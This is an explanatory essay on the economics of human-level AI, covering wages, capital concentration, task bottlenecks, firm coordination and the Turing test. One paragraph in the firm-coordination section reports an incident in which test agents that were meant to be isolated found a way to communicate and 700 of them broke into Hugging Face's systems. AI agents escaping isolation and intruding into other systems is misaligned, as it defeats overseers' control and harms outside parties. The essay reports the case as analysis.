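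Restrepo finds that total wages rise, while Korinek and Suh find that they collapse, largely because the two models start from different economies. In Restrepo's proof, the economy before AGI has no compute, and other machines play no part. Korinek and Suh's workers begin with a large stock of machines that require labor. A zone without AI would have to compete with fully automated firms to rent those machines, just as it would have to rent land. If technology does not improve, the wage after full automation in Korinek and Suh's model equals what workers would earn with no machines. Restrepo's guarantee still holds in that case, but the pay it guarantees is much lower than today's.

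### Horses and comparative advantage

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief expected the role of people in production to diminish just as tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Lower pay could not have kept them in use, because their work had become worth less than their feed.

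The usual reply is comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why a country can gain from trade even if it is worse at making everything. Suppose a unit of compute can do ten audits or teach five lessons in a day, and a person can do one audit or teach one lesson. Each lesson taught with compute means two fewer audits, while each lesson taught by a person means only one fewer. Both sides gain if people teach and computers do the audits, and people will have useful work as long as compute is scarce.

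This shows that people could find work, but not how much it would pay. Restrepo adds that a much larger trading partner does not specialise completely. If there is far more compute than human labour, people cannot meet the demand for lessons, so computers teach too. A lesson then trades for two audits, because that is what a computer gives up to teach it. Human teachers still gain from trade, since a day's work gets them two audits instead of one. But they earn the value of a fifth of a unit of compute, however large the economy becomes, so comparative advantage does not make wages keep up with output.

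Ricardo also came to doubt that machines always benefit workers. As the economist Paul Krugman recounts, Ricardo wrote in the 1821 edition of the same book that replacing labour with machinery is "often very injurious" to labourers.

The comparison with horses is weaker in one important respect, because people can own capital and vote on how the income from it is shared. Those who own capital or receive part of its income can live well even if their labour is worth little.

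### Who would receive the income

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel conclude in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right once machines can do all work. Until now, accumulating capital has lowered the return on it and raised wages, because machines needed workers. This check on inequality would disappear if machines needed no workers.

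Capital is much more concentrated than labour income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel report that in the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

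Inequality could rise further than that, because different people own different kinds of capital. Poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would contribute little to an automated economy. The largest gains might go to private companies, whose shares most people cannot buy. These companies now hold 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000. Growiec and colleagues expect ownership of AI to be even more concentrated than that of other capital, because training leading models is so expensive that a few companies dominate the market. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine cheap labour with imported machines and methods.

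In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income could rise to 70 or 80 percent, but considers 100 percent an extreme case. To reach it, capital would have to outgrow labour forever, so new machines would always have to earn enough to reward savers and cover their own loss of value. If savers want 3 percent a year and AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year, the return must stay above 33 percent however many machines there are. The argument about hardware losing value is incomplete, because this happens when new hardware does the same work more cheaply, which also makes workers cheaper to replace.

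Albrecht's argument that scarce land could stop the accumulation is stronger. Korinek and Suh's model with a scarce resource supports it, since labour's share stops falling before it reaches zero. But wages have already collapsed by then, so a positive labour share does little to protect workers. Trammell raised a different objection in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, pointing out that some goods are valuable because a human being provides them. *What will be scarce?* predicts that workers will move into producing such goods.

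To share the income more widely, Restrepo suggests paying a universal income or treating compute as a public resource. Growiec and colleagues favour giving everyone a stake in the capital, or a basic income that is funded by a tax on capital income and rises with it. Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, which they think would have to be global because factories that need no workers could move almost anywhere.

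Albrecht objects that a tax on capital would hurt workers while their wages still matter. Savers who want a certain return after tax would fund fewer machines until returns rose enough to cover the tax, and with less equipment per worker, wages would fall. A global agreement would stop capital from moving abroad, but it would not stop people from saving less. The objection is serious today, while labour earns most income, but weakens as labour's share falls. If labour earned 5 percent of national income, a tax that cut wages by a fifth would cost workers 1 percent of national income, and the government could pay them back several times over from the revenue. Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital would slow growth, and more so after full automation than now. They note that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would avoid this slowdown but would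 not stop the ownership of capital from becoming more concentrated.

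## The case that unautomated tasks would hold growth back

A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its users produce nowhere near 100 million times as much. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, whose equation for research appeared in the growth models above, attributes this to the work that computers leave to people, such as deciding which calculations are worth doing. Jones expects AI to change the world much more than the internet did, and thinks growth may well accelerate. But every essential task that machines cannot do becomes a weak link, and he expects these weak links to delay the largest gains by decades.

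The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer, who named a theory of production after the O-ring, the type of rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) compares the economy to a car with some parts that could survive 300 miles an hour and others that limit how fast it can go.

### Why the scarcest task sets the limit

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, express this as a formula. Output Y depends on many tasks. Y₁ is the amount of the first task that gets done, α₁ is its importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks:

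Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below one, the inner exponent is negative. Doing more of a task then shrinks its term towards zero, and the terms for the scarce tasks make up most of the sum. If σ is 0.5, both exponents equal −1 and the formula becomes much simpler:

1/Y = α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …

Suppose a firm's output depends equally on designing products and on selling them, and that both tasks and output start at 100. If AI makes design ten times as plentiful, output rises to 182. Even with unlimited design, output can reach only 200 unless the firm also does more selling. If the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks were one or more, unlimited design would mean unlimited output.

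### Making cognitive work free

Design accounted for half the firm's income before AI arrived, and making it free doubled output. More generally, suppose tasks that account for a share s of income become free while the inputs to the other tasks stay fixed. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s).

That rule leaves out the people who used to do the automated tasks. If they move to the remaining tasks, more of those tasks get done too. In the simplest case, people do all the work at first and are equally good at every task. Automating half the tasks then puts twice as many people on each remaining one, which doubles output a second time.

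| Share of income earned by the tasks that become free | Output if other inputs stay fixed | Output if freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | × 1.02 | × 1.04 |
| 25 percent | × 1.33 | × 1.78 |
| 50 percent | × 2 | × 4 |
| 90 percent | × 10 | × 100 |
| 99 percent | × 100 | × 10,000 |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. With other inputs fixed, output doubles each time the share of tasks left to people halves. Automating the first half of tasks doubles output, and so does going from 98 to 99 percent.

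Cognitive labour earns roughly a quarter of income, by the earlier estimate, so making all of it free would raise output by about a third if nothing else changed. The last column overstates the gain from moving workers into the remaining jobs, because about 40 percent of income goes to machines and buildings, whose number would stay the same. If labour earns the other 60 percent, and former office workers do the remaining jobs as well as the people already in them, those jobs would have about 70 percent more labour and output would rise by about two thirds. Many former office workers would do these jobs less well, at least at first, so the gain would probably fall between a third and two thirds.

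A gain of that size would be small for a technology that did all office work for free, but large by historical standards. Spread over ten years, it would add three to five percentage points to annual growth, more than doubling the usual American rate. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people and machines improved at the remaining tasks.

Those tasks would also take a growing share of spending, a pattern called Baumol's cost disease after the economist William Baumol. Slides published by the Hoover Institution (2025) describe an economy in which people do a steadily shrinking set of tasks and still earn two thirds of GDP, because their tasks are scarce and essential. Jones sees a similar pattern within single occupations. Because their job involves much besides reading scans, radiologists are more numerous and better paid now than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said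 that hospitals should stop training them.

### Estimates of the elasticity

For other elasticities, the multiplier with fixed inputs is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where s is the share of GDP earned by the work made free and σ is the elasticity. If cognitive labour earns a third of GDP, as Jones and Tonetti assume, making it free raises output by about 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, 50 percent at 0.5 and nearly 240 percent at 0.75. The case for slow growth therefore depends on an elasticity well below one.

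Economists have mostly estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as a whole, rather than between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies, by Gechert and colleagues, that favours a mean of 0.3, and estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Alwyn Young and 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks themselves are.

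Spending on computers supports the same conclusion. Computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even as the amount of computing grew enormously. By Nordhaus's test, this fall means computers do not easily replace other inputs.

This is good evidence that the elasticity has been below one, but it does not establish its exact value. Successive versions of Jones and Tonetti's paper have used 0.5, then 0.3, then 0.2. If AI made half of all inputs free, output would double with an elasticity of 0.5, rise by 35 percent with 0.3 and rise by only 19 percent with 0.2. Conversable Economist quotes the 19 percent figure from the published version of Jones's essay, as the gain from replacing all cognitive labour.

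The elasticity might also be higher over several decades than over a few years, because firms can redesign production to avoid a bottleneck. If no robot can rewire an old house, for example, builders may eventually put up more new houses with wiring that machines installed in a factory. Estimates from an economy in which firms designed production around human workers could therefore be too low.

### What automation has contributed since 1950

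Jones and Tonetti also use the model to ask how much of past growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) came from automation. In their model, a firm automates a task once a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do.

To calculate that gain, they needed to know what share of tasks machines had taken over. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry that people could do in principle, including those that machines now do entirely. They then asked it what fraction of each task was automated at ten-year intervals and averaged the answers. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 1.7 percent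 of the tasks that people still did.

Concentrating workers on fewer tasks makes labour more productive, as in the table above. With an elasticity of 0.3, automation at 1.7 percent a year raises the productivity of labour by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percent a year. The data show growth of 2.3 percent, so automation explains all of it, and the improvement of people at their own tasks, together with every other source of growth, contributes about −0.1 percent. Productivity growth then breaks down as follows:

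1.2 percent = −0.1 percent + 0.35 × 3.6 percent

Here 0.35 is capital's share of income, and 3.6 percent is how much faster machines improved each year than people did.

Jones and Tonetti then imagine that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept getting better machines for the old ones. At least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero.

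The calculation assumes that firms first automate tasks that take more labour than average. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. The 87 percent figure also depends on the elasticity. It falls to 57 percent at an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134 percent at 0.5, which would mean that everything except automation had, combined, reduced productivity.

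The weakest part is the count of automated tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If the true automation rate were half ChatGPT's estimate, machines' lead over people would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see whether the answers agree, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Two simulations of the future

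To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They run the model with two rates of machine improvement, one from American business as a whole and one from the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in business overall | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
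|---|---|---|
| Annual lead of machines over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Later growth | 2.5 percent in 2075 | Nearly 10 percent in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but not for more than 75 years | Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 |
| If people must always do 3 percent of tasks | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5 percent | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5 percent |

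In the slower simulation, average income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. The faster simulation starts with growth at about twice the rate the American economy has averaged, so the economy is not on that path yet. These figures come from the March 2026 version. By May, Jones was presenting a faster scenario called "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. The slower scenario had hardly changed.

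Jones and Tonetti hope the delay will give people time to deal with inequality and the dangers of AI, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of their talk. But Jones argues that an attacker needs to break only one link, while growth depends on improving nearly all of them. A system that is superhuman at software engineering could therefore help someone hack a bank long before it made the economy grow much faster.

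### Lower estimates for the next decade

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over ten years range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points (Shenk 2026, *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*). The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, at the bottom of this range, is that AI will add less than 0.1 points a year to total factor productivity.

Acemoglu relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a small improvement in some tasks raises total productivity by the cost saving multiplied by those tasks' share of GDP. If AI cut costs by 15 percent in tasks that make up 5 percent of GDP, productivity would rise by 0.75 percent, or less than 0.1 percent a year over a decade. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) explains that Acemoglu also distinguishes tasks that AI can learn easily, because anyone can check the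 result, from harder tasks that require judgement about the context.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year that some of the numbers Acemoglu had chosen were too low. Their estimate was 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times his. Both estimates depend on how many tasks AI can do and how much it saves on each, which change as AI improves. We can infer little from them about human-level AI, which would by definition do most cognitive tasks.

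### Whether history is a guide

Critics accept most of the mathematics but reject the use of past data to predict what AI will do. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that little in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its main parts ten years ago. New ideas in the model improve machines in general, whereas real companies have strong reasons to direct research at the worst bottlenecks. The model also doesn't separately represent AI improving AI, and it assumes that AI won't change how efficiently scientists turn effort into discoveries.

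*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that learn from data. When one task cannot easily make up for another, investment flows to the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading. But firms have always had reasons to work on their worst bottlenecks, so the historical automation rate already includes much of this effect. This objection to the bottleneck argument is stronger if AI makes it easier to solve problems that earlier research could not.

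Coey also suggests that the model include digital workers, whose number could grow much faster than the human population. Jones and Tonetti's machines already include software that does a person's work, so this addition would matter only if digital workers could do the tasks now left to people. Another of Coey's suggestions is to let machines help people with bottleneck tasks instead of replacing them. A nurse whose AI assistant does the paperwork can see more patients, and a model in which either the nurse or the machine does the whole task leaves out that gain. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

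The blog Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many kinds of work. They list tasks that people seem likely to keep for several decades, including running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on, if general-purpose robots arrive on time. After that, energy and other physical inputs would limit growth.

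This objection is serious because the historical rate comes from machines that engineers built for one task at a time. A system that could learn any job might take over the remaining tasks at nearly the same time. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth also explodes once machines can do everything.

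They reply that automating nearly every task has very different effects from automating every task. If people must always do 5 percent of tasks, making the other 95 percent free multiplies output by 20 at an elasticity of 0.5 with other inputs fixed, or by less than four at an elasticity of 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. Jones cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the American defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for them. A system can match people on most tests and still fail at the few tasks that matter most for growth. The critics' forecast therefore holds only if AI is general enough to handle the last few percent of essential work, and high scores on cognitive benchmarks cannot show that it is.

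### Measurements that could settle the dispute

Growth figures should soon show whether the economy is following the faster simulation, in which growth passes 6 percent by 2030, but they will not show whether machines can eventually do every task. In the slower simulation, the economy's path looks the same for 75 years whether or not some tasks always require humans.

Economists could measure the elasticity in industries where AI has made one task almost free. Suppose programming accounted for 20 percent of an industry's costs. With other inputs unchanged, free programming should raise output by about 10 percent if the elasticity is 0.3, 25 percent if it is 0.5, and 60 percent if it is near 0.7. The measurement has to cover the whole industry, because a single company can also grow by taking customers from its rivals.

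The most useful measurement would be a better count of the tasks that people still do. Experts in each industry could agree on a fixed list of essential tasks and check every year which ones run without human labour. If machines did 81 percent of tasks in 2023, people would still do about 17 percent in 2030 at the historical automation rate and about 14 percent at the computer industry's rate, a difference that would be hard to detect. But if Bayesian Investor is right, AI will be better than people at nearly all the essential tasks by 2030, and the share that people still do should be falling much faster than either rate implies.

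## The case that matching one person is the wrong threshold

Most economic models of AGI include a date on which machines become able to do everything that people do. Some critics think no such date exists, because AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others. Some think little would happen on that date, because economic effects depend on adoption, and others think it has already passed. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), from Google DeepMind, makes the most detailed argument. It points out that AI systems have to compete with firms, which are much more capable than any one employee.

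### Uneven abilities

Suppose that office work requires ten abilities and that AI reaches the human level in one more of them each year. AGI arrives in year six if it means having most of these abilities, and in year ten if it means having all of them. By year ten, AI may be superhuman at the first few. Neither year differs much from the year before, because AI reaches the human level in only one more ability.

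Real systems are at least as uneven. GPT-6 Astra scores almost perfectly on research mathematics tests but below 50 percent on one test of practical computer work. Imas and colleagues collect examples from slightly older systems. Commercial legal tools were more accurate than practising lawyers at research (80 percent to 71) but scored nine points lower on tasks that required judgement about the context. AI agents scored four times as high as human experts on two-hour research engineering projects but half as high on projects of 32 to 48 hours. Hendrycks and colleagues test each ability separately, which describes such systems better than a single verdict on whether they are AGI.

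AI could also have large economic effects well before it matches people at everything. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In that scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year and labour's share of income falls from 60 percent to 45 percent. AI could do that much of the work while remaining worse than people at the rest.

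A threshold without a precise location can still matter. Nobody can name the day a child becomes an adult, but employers have good reasons to treat a ten-year-old and a thirty-year-old differently. The objection is more serious if AI's weakest abilities lag decades behind its best ones, because the economic effects would then take decades too.

### Impact follows adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different argument, which would apply even if AI matched people at everything on the same day. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting them, which is usually the slowest stage. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners rearranged the buildings around it. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used program for predicting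 sepsis in hospital patients missed two thirds of cases, and experiences like that make hospitals cautious.

In *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, published the same year, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no level of capability would have sudden effects. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose power was obvious from the first test and did not depend on thousands of businesses learning to use it. A company that announced AGI tomorrow would still have to sell it to hospitals, banks and government offices.

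Sarma and colleagues also distinguish technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. The 69-year gap between the two survey dates they cite is weak evidence about the speed of adoption, because the median date for the full automation of labour was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey.

The comparison with electricity may underestimate AI. An AI system that learned as well as a new employee could help with its own adoption, for example by reading a factory's plans and suggesting a better layout, which an electric motor could not do. Firms built around AI could also take customers from those that were slow to change. Neither effect would remove the need for licences or settle who pays when a machine makes a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for medicine, law and government, and weaker for software or marketing.

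### The claim that AI has already reached human level

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. They apply the same standard to machines as to people. No person is expert in every field or free of error, so in their view a fair test cannot require a machine to be either. Models hold fluent conversations, solve problems in many academic subjects and have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which they argue would be ample evidence of general intelligence in a person.

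Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have long held that language models reproduce patterns from their training data and fail on really new problems. This objection has lost force since GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median player. A more serious problem is that models such as GPT-5 lack lasting memory, since a person who could not remember last week's work would struggle in most jobs, however well they did in exams.

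If Chen and his co-authors are right, an economy can have human-level AI without any jump in growth, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Defenders of the threshold can answer that the relevant standard was always the ability to hold down a job, not to pass exams or converse, and that the economy will change when AI meets it.

### Why the comparison should be with firms

AI systems beat most people on many tests, yet the economy has changed little. Imas attributes this partly to comparing AI with individual people, and calls the solo AI agent "the wrong economic object". A customer who needs software usually buys it from a company, which combines people with different strengths, so an AI system could be better than the company's average employee and still lose the customer to the company.

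Copies of one AI model cannot combine their strengths in this way, because they all have the same strengths. A thousand copies of a programmer who writes badly will all write bad documentation. Imas and colleagues call the combined ability of a varied team "mosaic intelligence".

The team also tested 100 people in mathematics, verbal reasoning, science, pattern recognition, culture and economics, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026). A person's score in one field barely predicted their score in another, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32 percent better than random pairs. The first result is surprising because psychologists have found for a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But the argument requires only that workers differ somewhat, and years of training make an engineer and a lawyer very different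 even if they started with similar abilities.

*Organizing Intelligence* models every worker, human or AI, as having two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at particular tasks, and it raises output by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it determines how large a firm can become before extra members get in each other's way. Human firms reach this limit because managers have limited attention, instructions lose detail as they pass between people, and employees have goals of their own. These constraints are one answer to the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 question of why a single giant firm does not employ everyone.

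### An economy of 14 workers

| Workers | Coding skill | Writing skill | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 coders | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 6 writers | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 2 coordinators | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

Products need both code and text, so each skill is a weak link. A firm's competence depends on the average skills of its members:

competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder or a writer working alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5, although none of its members is good at both.

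Output per member also depends on the number of members, m, and their average coordination, c:

output per member = competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The second term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The third is the cost of working together, which keeps rising with size as long as c is below 1. Output per member is highest when:

m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

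The best team size for coders and writers is six. A balanced team of six makes 13.8 units per member and sells them at 0.30 each, so each member earns 4.13. Prices and earnings here are multiples of the cost of running one AI copy. Coordinators would earn 0.70 each working alone, since they code and write badly. In a team they earn 2.41 each, because they make everyone else more productive, and the coders and writers earn slightly more, 4.15 each.

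Now suppose firms can also run AI copies with a competence of 1.69 and a coordination of 0.78, the averages for the 14 people judged one at a time. Copies working in groups of seven make 4.95 units each, so a unit costs 0.20 to make, and competition brings the price down to that level. Everyone keeps a job, because human teams are still much more productive than AI copies and all 14 people earn more than the 0.25 they could get outside this economy. But specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90, and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30.

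A specialist earns 2.90 because an AI firm that hires one needs 2.9 fewer copies. The cost of replacing people with compute limits their pay, as in Restrepo's model. Coordinators lose proportionally more because about seven of the specialists join AI firms, which leaves both coordinators in one firm with the other five.

Although specialists' wages fall after AI, each wage buys 14.4 units of the product instead of 13.8, because the price falls proportionally more. Specialists therefore lose only to the extent that they spend their money on other things, such as rent. Coordinators lose whatever they buy, since their wage buys 6.4 units of the product instead of 8.0.

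Even in this example, AI-only firms with the same coordination can undercut the original price once their competence passes 1.14, well below the human average of 1.69. Nothing special happens when AI reaches that average. Halving the cost of compute would also halve the required competence, to 0.57, so the price of AI work matters as much as its quality.

### Better skills or better teamwork

Imas and colleagues define four regimes. Minimal AGI at least matches the average person in competence and coordination, but it does not beat the best people at every task, and its coordination is below 1. Supercompetent AI beats everyone at every task, but its coordination is no higher than 1. Supercooperative AI has a coordination above 1 but does not beat the best people at every task. Artificial superintelligence beats everyone at every task and in coordination, and its coordination is above 1.

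| AI | Competence | Coordination | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | People with jobs | Best size of an AI firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 | – |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 | 7 copies |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 | 7 copies |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | About 13 | No limit |
| Superintelligence | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 | No limit |

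With supercompetent AI, the coordinators, who did worst on individual tests, become the best paid. The AI copies are brilliant at coding and writing but only average at working together, so they benefit from a good coordinator but not from another coder. Coding and writing account for only about 0.08 of a coordinator's 0.48 wage. The specialists in those skills move to a small niche market, where limited demand leaves room for human teams. When AI becomes good at teamwork too, it no longer needs the coordinators, and they start to lose their jobs.

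Specialists keep their jobs even alongside superintelligence, but only if they accept pay of about a quarter of what an AI copy costs to run. Imas and colleagues stress that this describes AI that has just become superintelligent, and they make no claim about employment if it improves further.

### Why jobs and firm size change later

Wages fall first, because people accept lower pay as long as they cannot do better elsewhere. Jobs disappear once pay can fall no further. Imas and colleagues show this by raising the income available outside the economy from 0.25 to 1, holding AI competence at 4 and gradually improving coordination. Human teams make 13.8 units per member, so with pay at its minimum of 1, each unit costs about 0.07. AI-only firms reach the same cost when their coordination is about 0.85. All 12 specialists have jobs until coordination passes that point, and then they all lose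 them at once, because every human-only firm has the same costs and fails at the same time.

Job losses can also be gradual. In another example, coordination stays at 0.96, and a firm that employs both people and AI cuts its specialists from 4.6 to zero (the model allows fractions of a worker) as AI competence rises from 3 to about 3.3. Losses tend to be gradual when people and AI work in the same firms, and sudden when they work in competing ones. Real specialists differ in skill and in what they could earn elsewhere, so even the sudden losses would probably be less abrupt than they are for the model's 12 equally good workers.

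Firm size also has a threshold, at a coordination of 1. By the formula above, the best size for an AI firm is seven copies when coordination is 0.78, 34 when it is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99. Above 1, every extra copy raises the output of the others, so the largest firm always has the lowest costs and one AI firm supplies nearly all of a large enough market. Two systems with coordination of 0.99 and 1.01 could perform identically on every existing test yet lead to very different economies. Imas and colleagues think that regulation, competition between AI suppliers and limited capacity would probably prevent such extreme concentration.

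In a large firm, total output grows roughly as m^c, where m is the number of workers. For people, c cannot exceed 1, but for AI it might, because copies of an AI share the same knowledge, can hand over their complete working notes and have no careers to advance. Current systems are well below 1. Toby Ord estimates that c is between 0.48 and 0.68 for teams of AI agents, so a hundred times as many agents would produce only 9 to 23 times as much. The estimates ignore the possibility that more agents would also finish sooner. Noam Brown of OpenAI attributes less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to cooperation between agents.

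One incident suggests that AI agents can organise themselves on a large scale. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was supposed to be testing in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure of coordination, because the agents shared false beliefs and neglected their assigned tasks. It was certainly a failure of control, but 700 agents acting together is hard to reconcile with the idea that they cannot cooperate.

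Some researchers expect AI to advance through cooperation. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) rejects the old picture of a single "titanic mind" that improves itself. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. If so, tests that compare one system with one person could miss its arrival.

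### In defence of the human level

Even a rough threshold can mark the point at which AI replaces whole jobs instead of single tasks. Suppose an insurance claims handler spends equal time on ten tasks. If AI does nine of them, one person can handle ten times as many claims, but the company still has to hire more people as claims increase. If AI does all ten, the company can run as many copies of the AI as it can afford. This is why Genewein and colleagues expect human-level AI to have profound effects.

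Replacing whole jobs would also make adoption easier. A firm that adopts a tool for part of a job has to redesign the rest, whereas a system that does the whole job could fill a vacancy with the same login and training as a new employee. Liability and licensing would still cause delays, but Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of adoption to rebuilding a factory would fit less well.

The defence works less well against Imas and colleagues, because most jobs include working with other people. An AI system that could do everything a good employee does would need to coordinate about as well as that employee. But such a system is close to what they call minimal AGI, which in their example has already cut wages by 30 to 46 percent. The human level is therefore a useful warning sign for pay, though employment and firm size may not change until later.

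### Evidence that would favour each side

If slow adoption is the main constraint, better models should have little effect on output for years, even in fields with few legal barriers. If replacing whole jobs matters most, an occupation's pay and employment should change slowly while AI takes over some of its tasks, then quickly once a single system can do them all. The objection that AI's abilities are uneven would weaken if its worst abilities caught up with its best within a year or two.

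Imas and colleagues predict that wages will respond before employment does, so AI could be having an effect even while job numbers hold steady. To measure coordination directly, they propose testing how output grows as more identical copies work together, with the compute for each copy held fixed. They would also track how much firms spend on AI compared with wages. If c rose towards 1 with each new generation of models, large AI-only firms could soon follow. If such firms became large while c stayed near 0.6, something other than coordination must have been keeping them small.

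## What matching human performance would show about minds

A firm that replaces an insurance claims handler with AI needs to know only whether the AI does the work. Equal performance might also show that the system is intelligent, that it understands or experiences something, or that it has moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake and people could wrong it. These can occur separately. For example, an AI system might handle claims perfectly without feeling anything, and a newborn baby has full moral status even though it can't do any job.

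### The Turing test

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. A computer then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version now called the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

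Typing hides appearance and voice, but a conversation can still cover almost any subject. Turing accepted that a machine might think so differently from people that it failed the game, so failure would prove little. But we judge that other people think from what they say and do, since nobody can inspect another person's experience, and he saw no good reason to hold a machine that succeeded to a stricter standard. An examiner who doubts that a student understands a sonnet asks why the poet wrote "a summer's day" and not "a spring day". A machine that kept answering such questions well would deserve the same verdict as a student who did.

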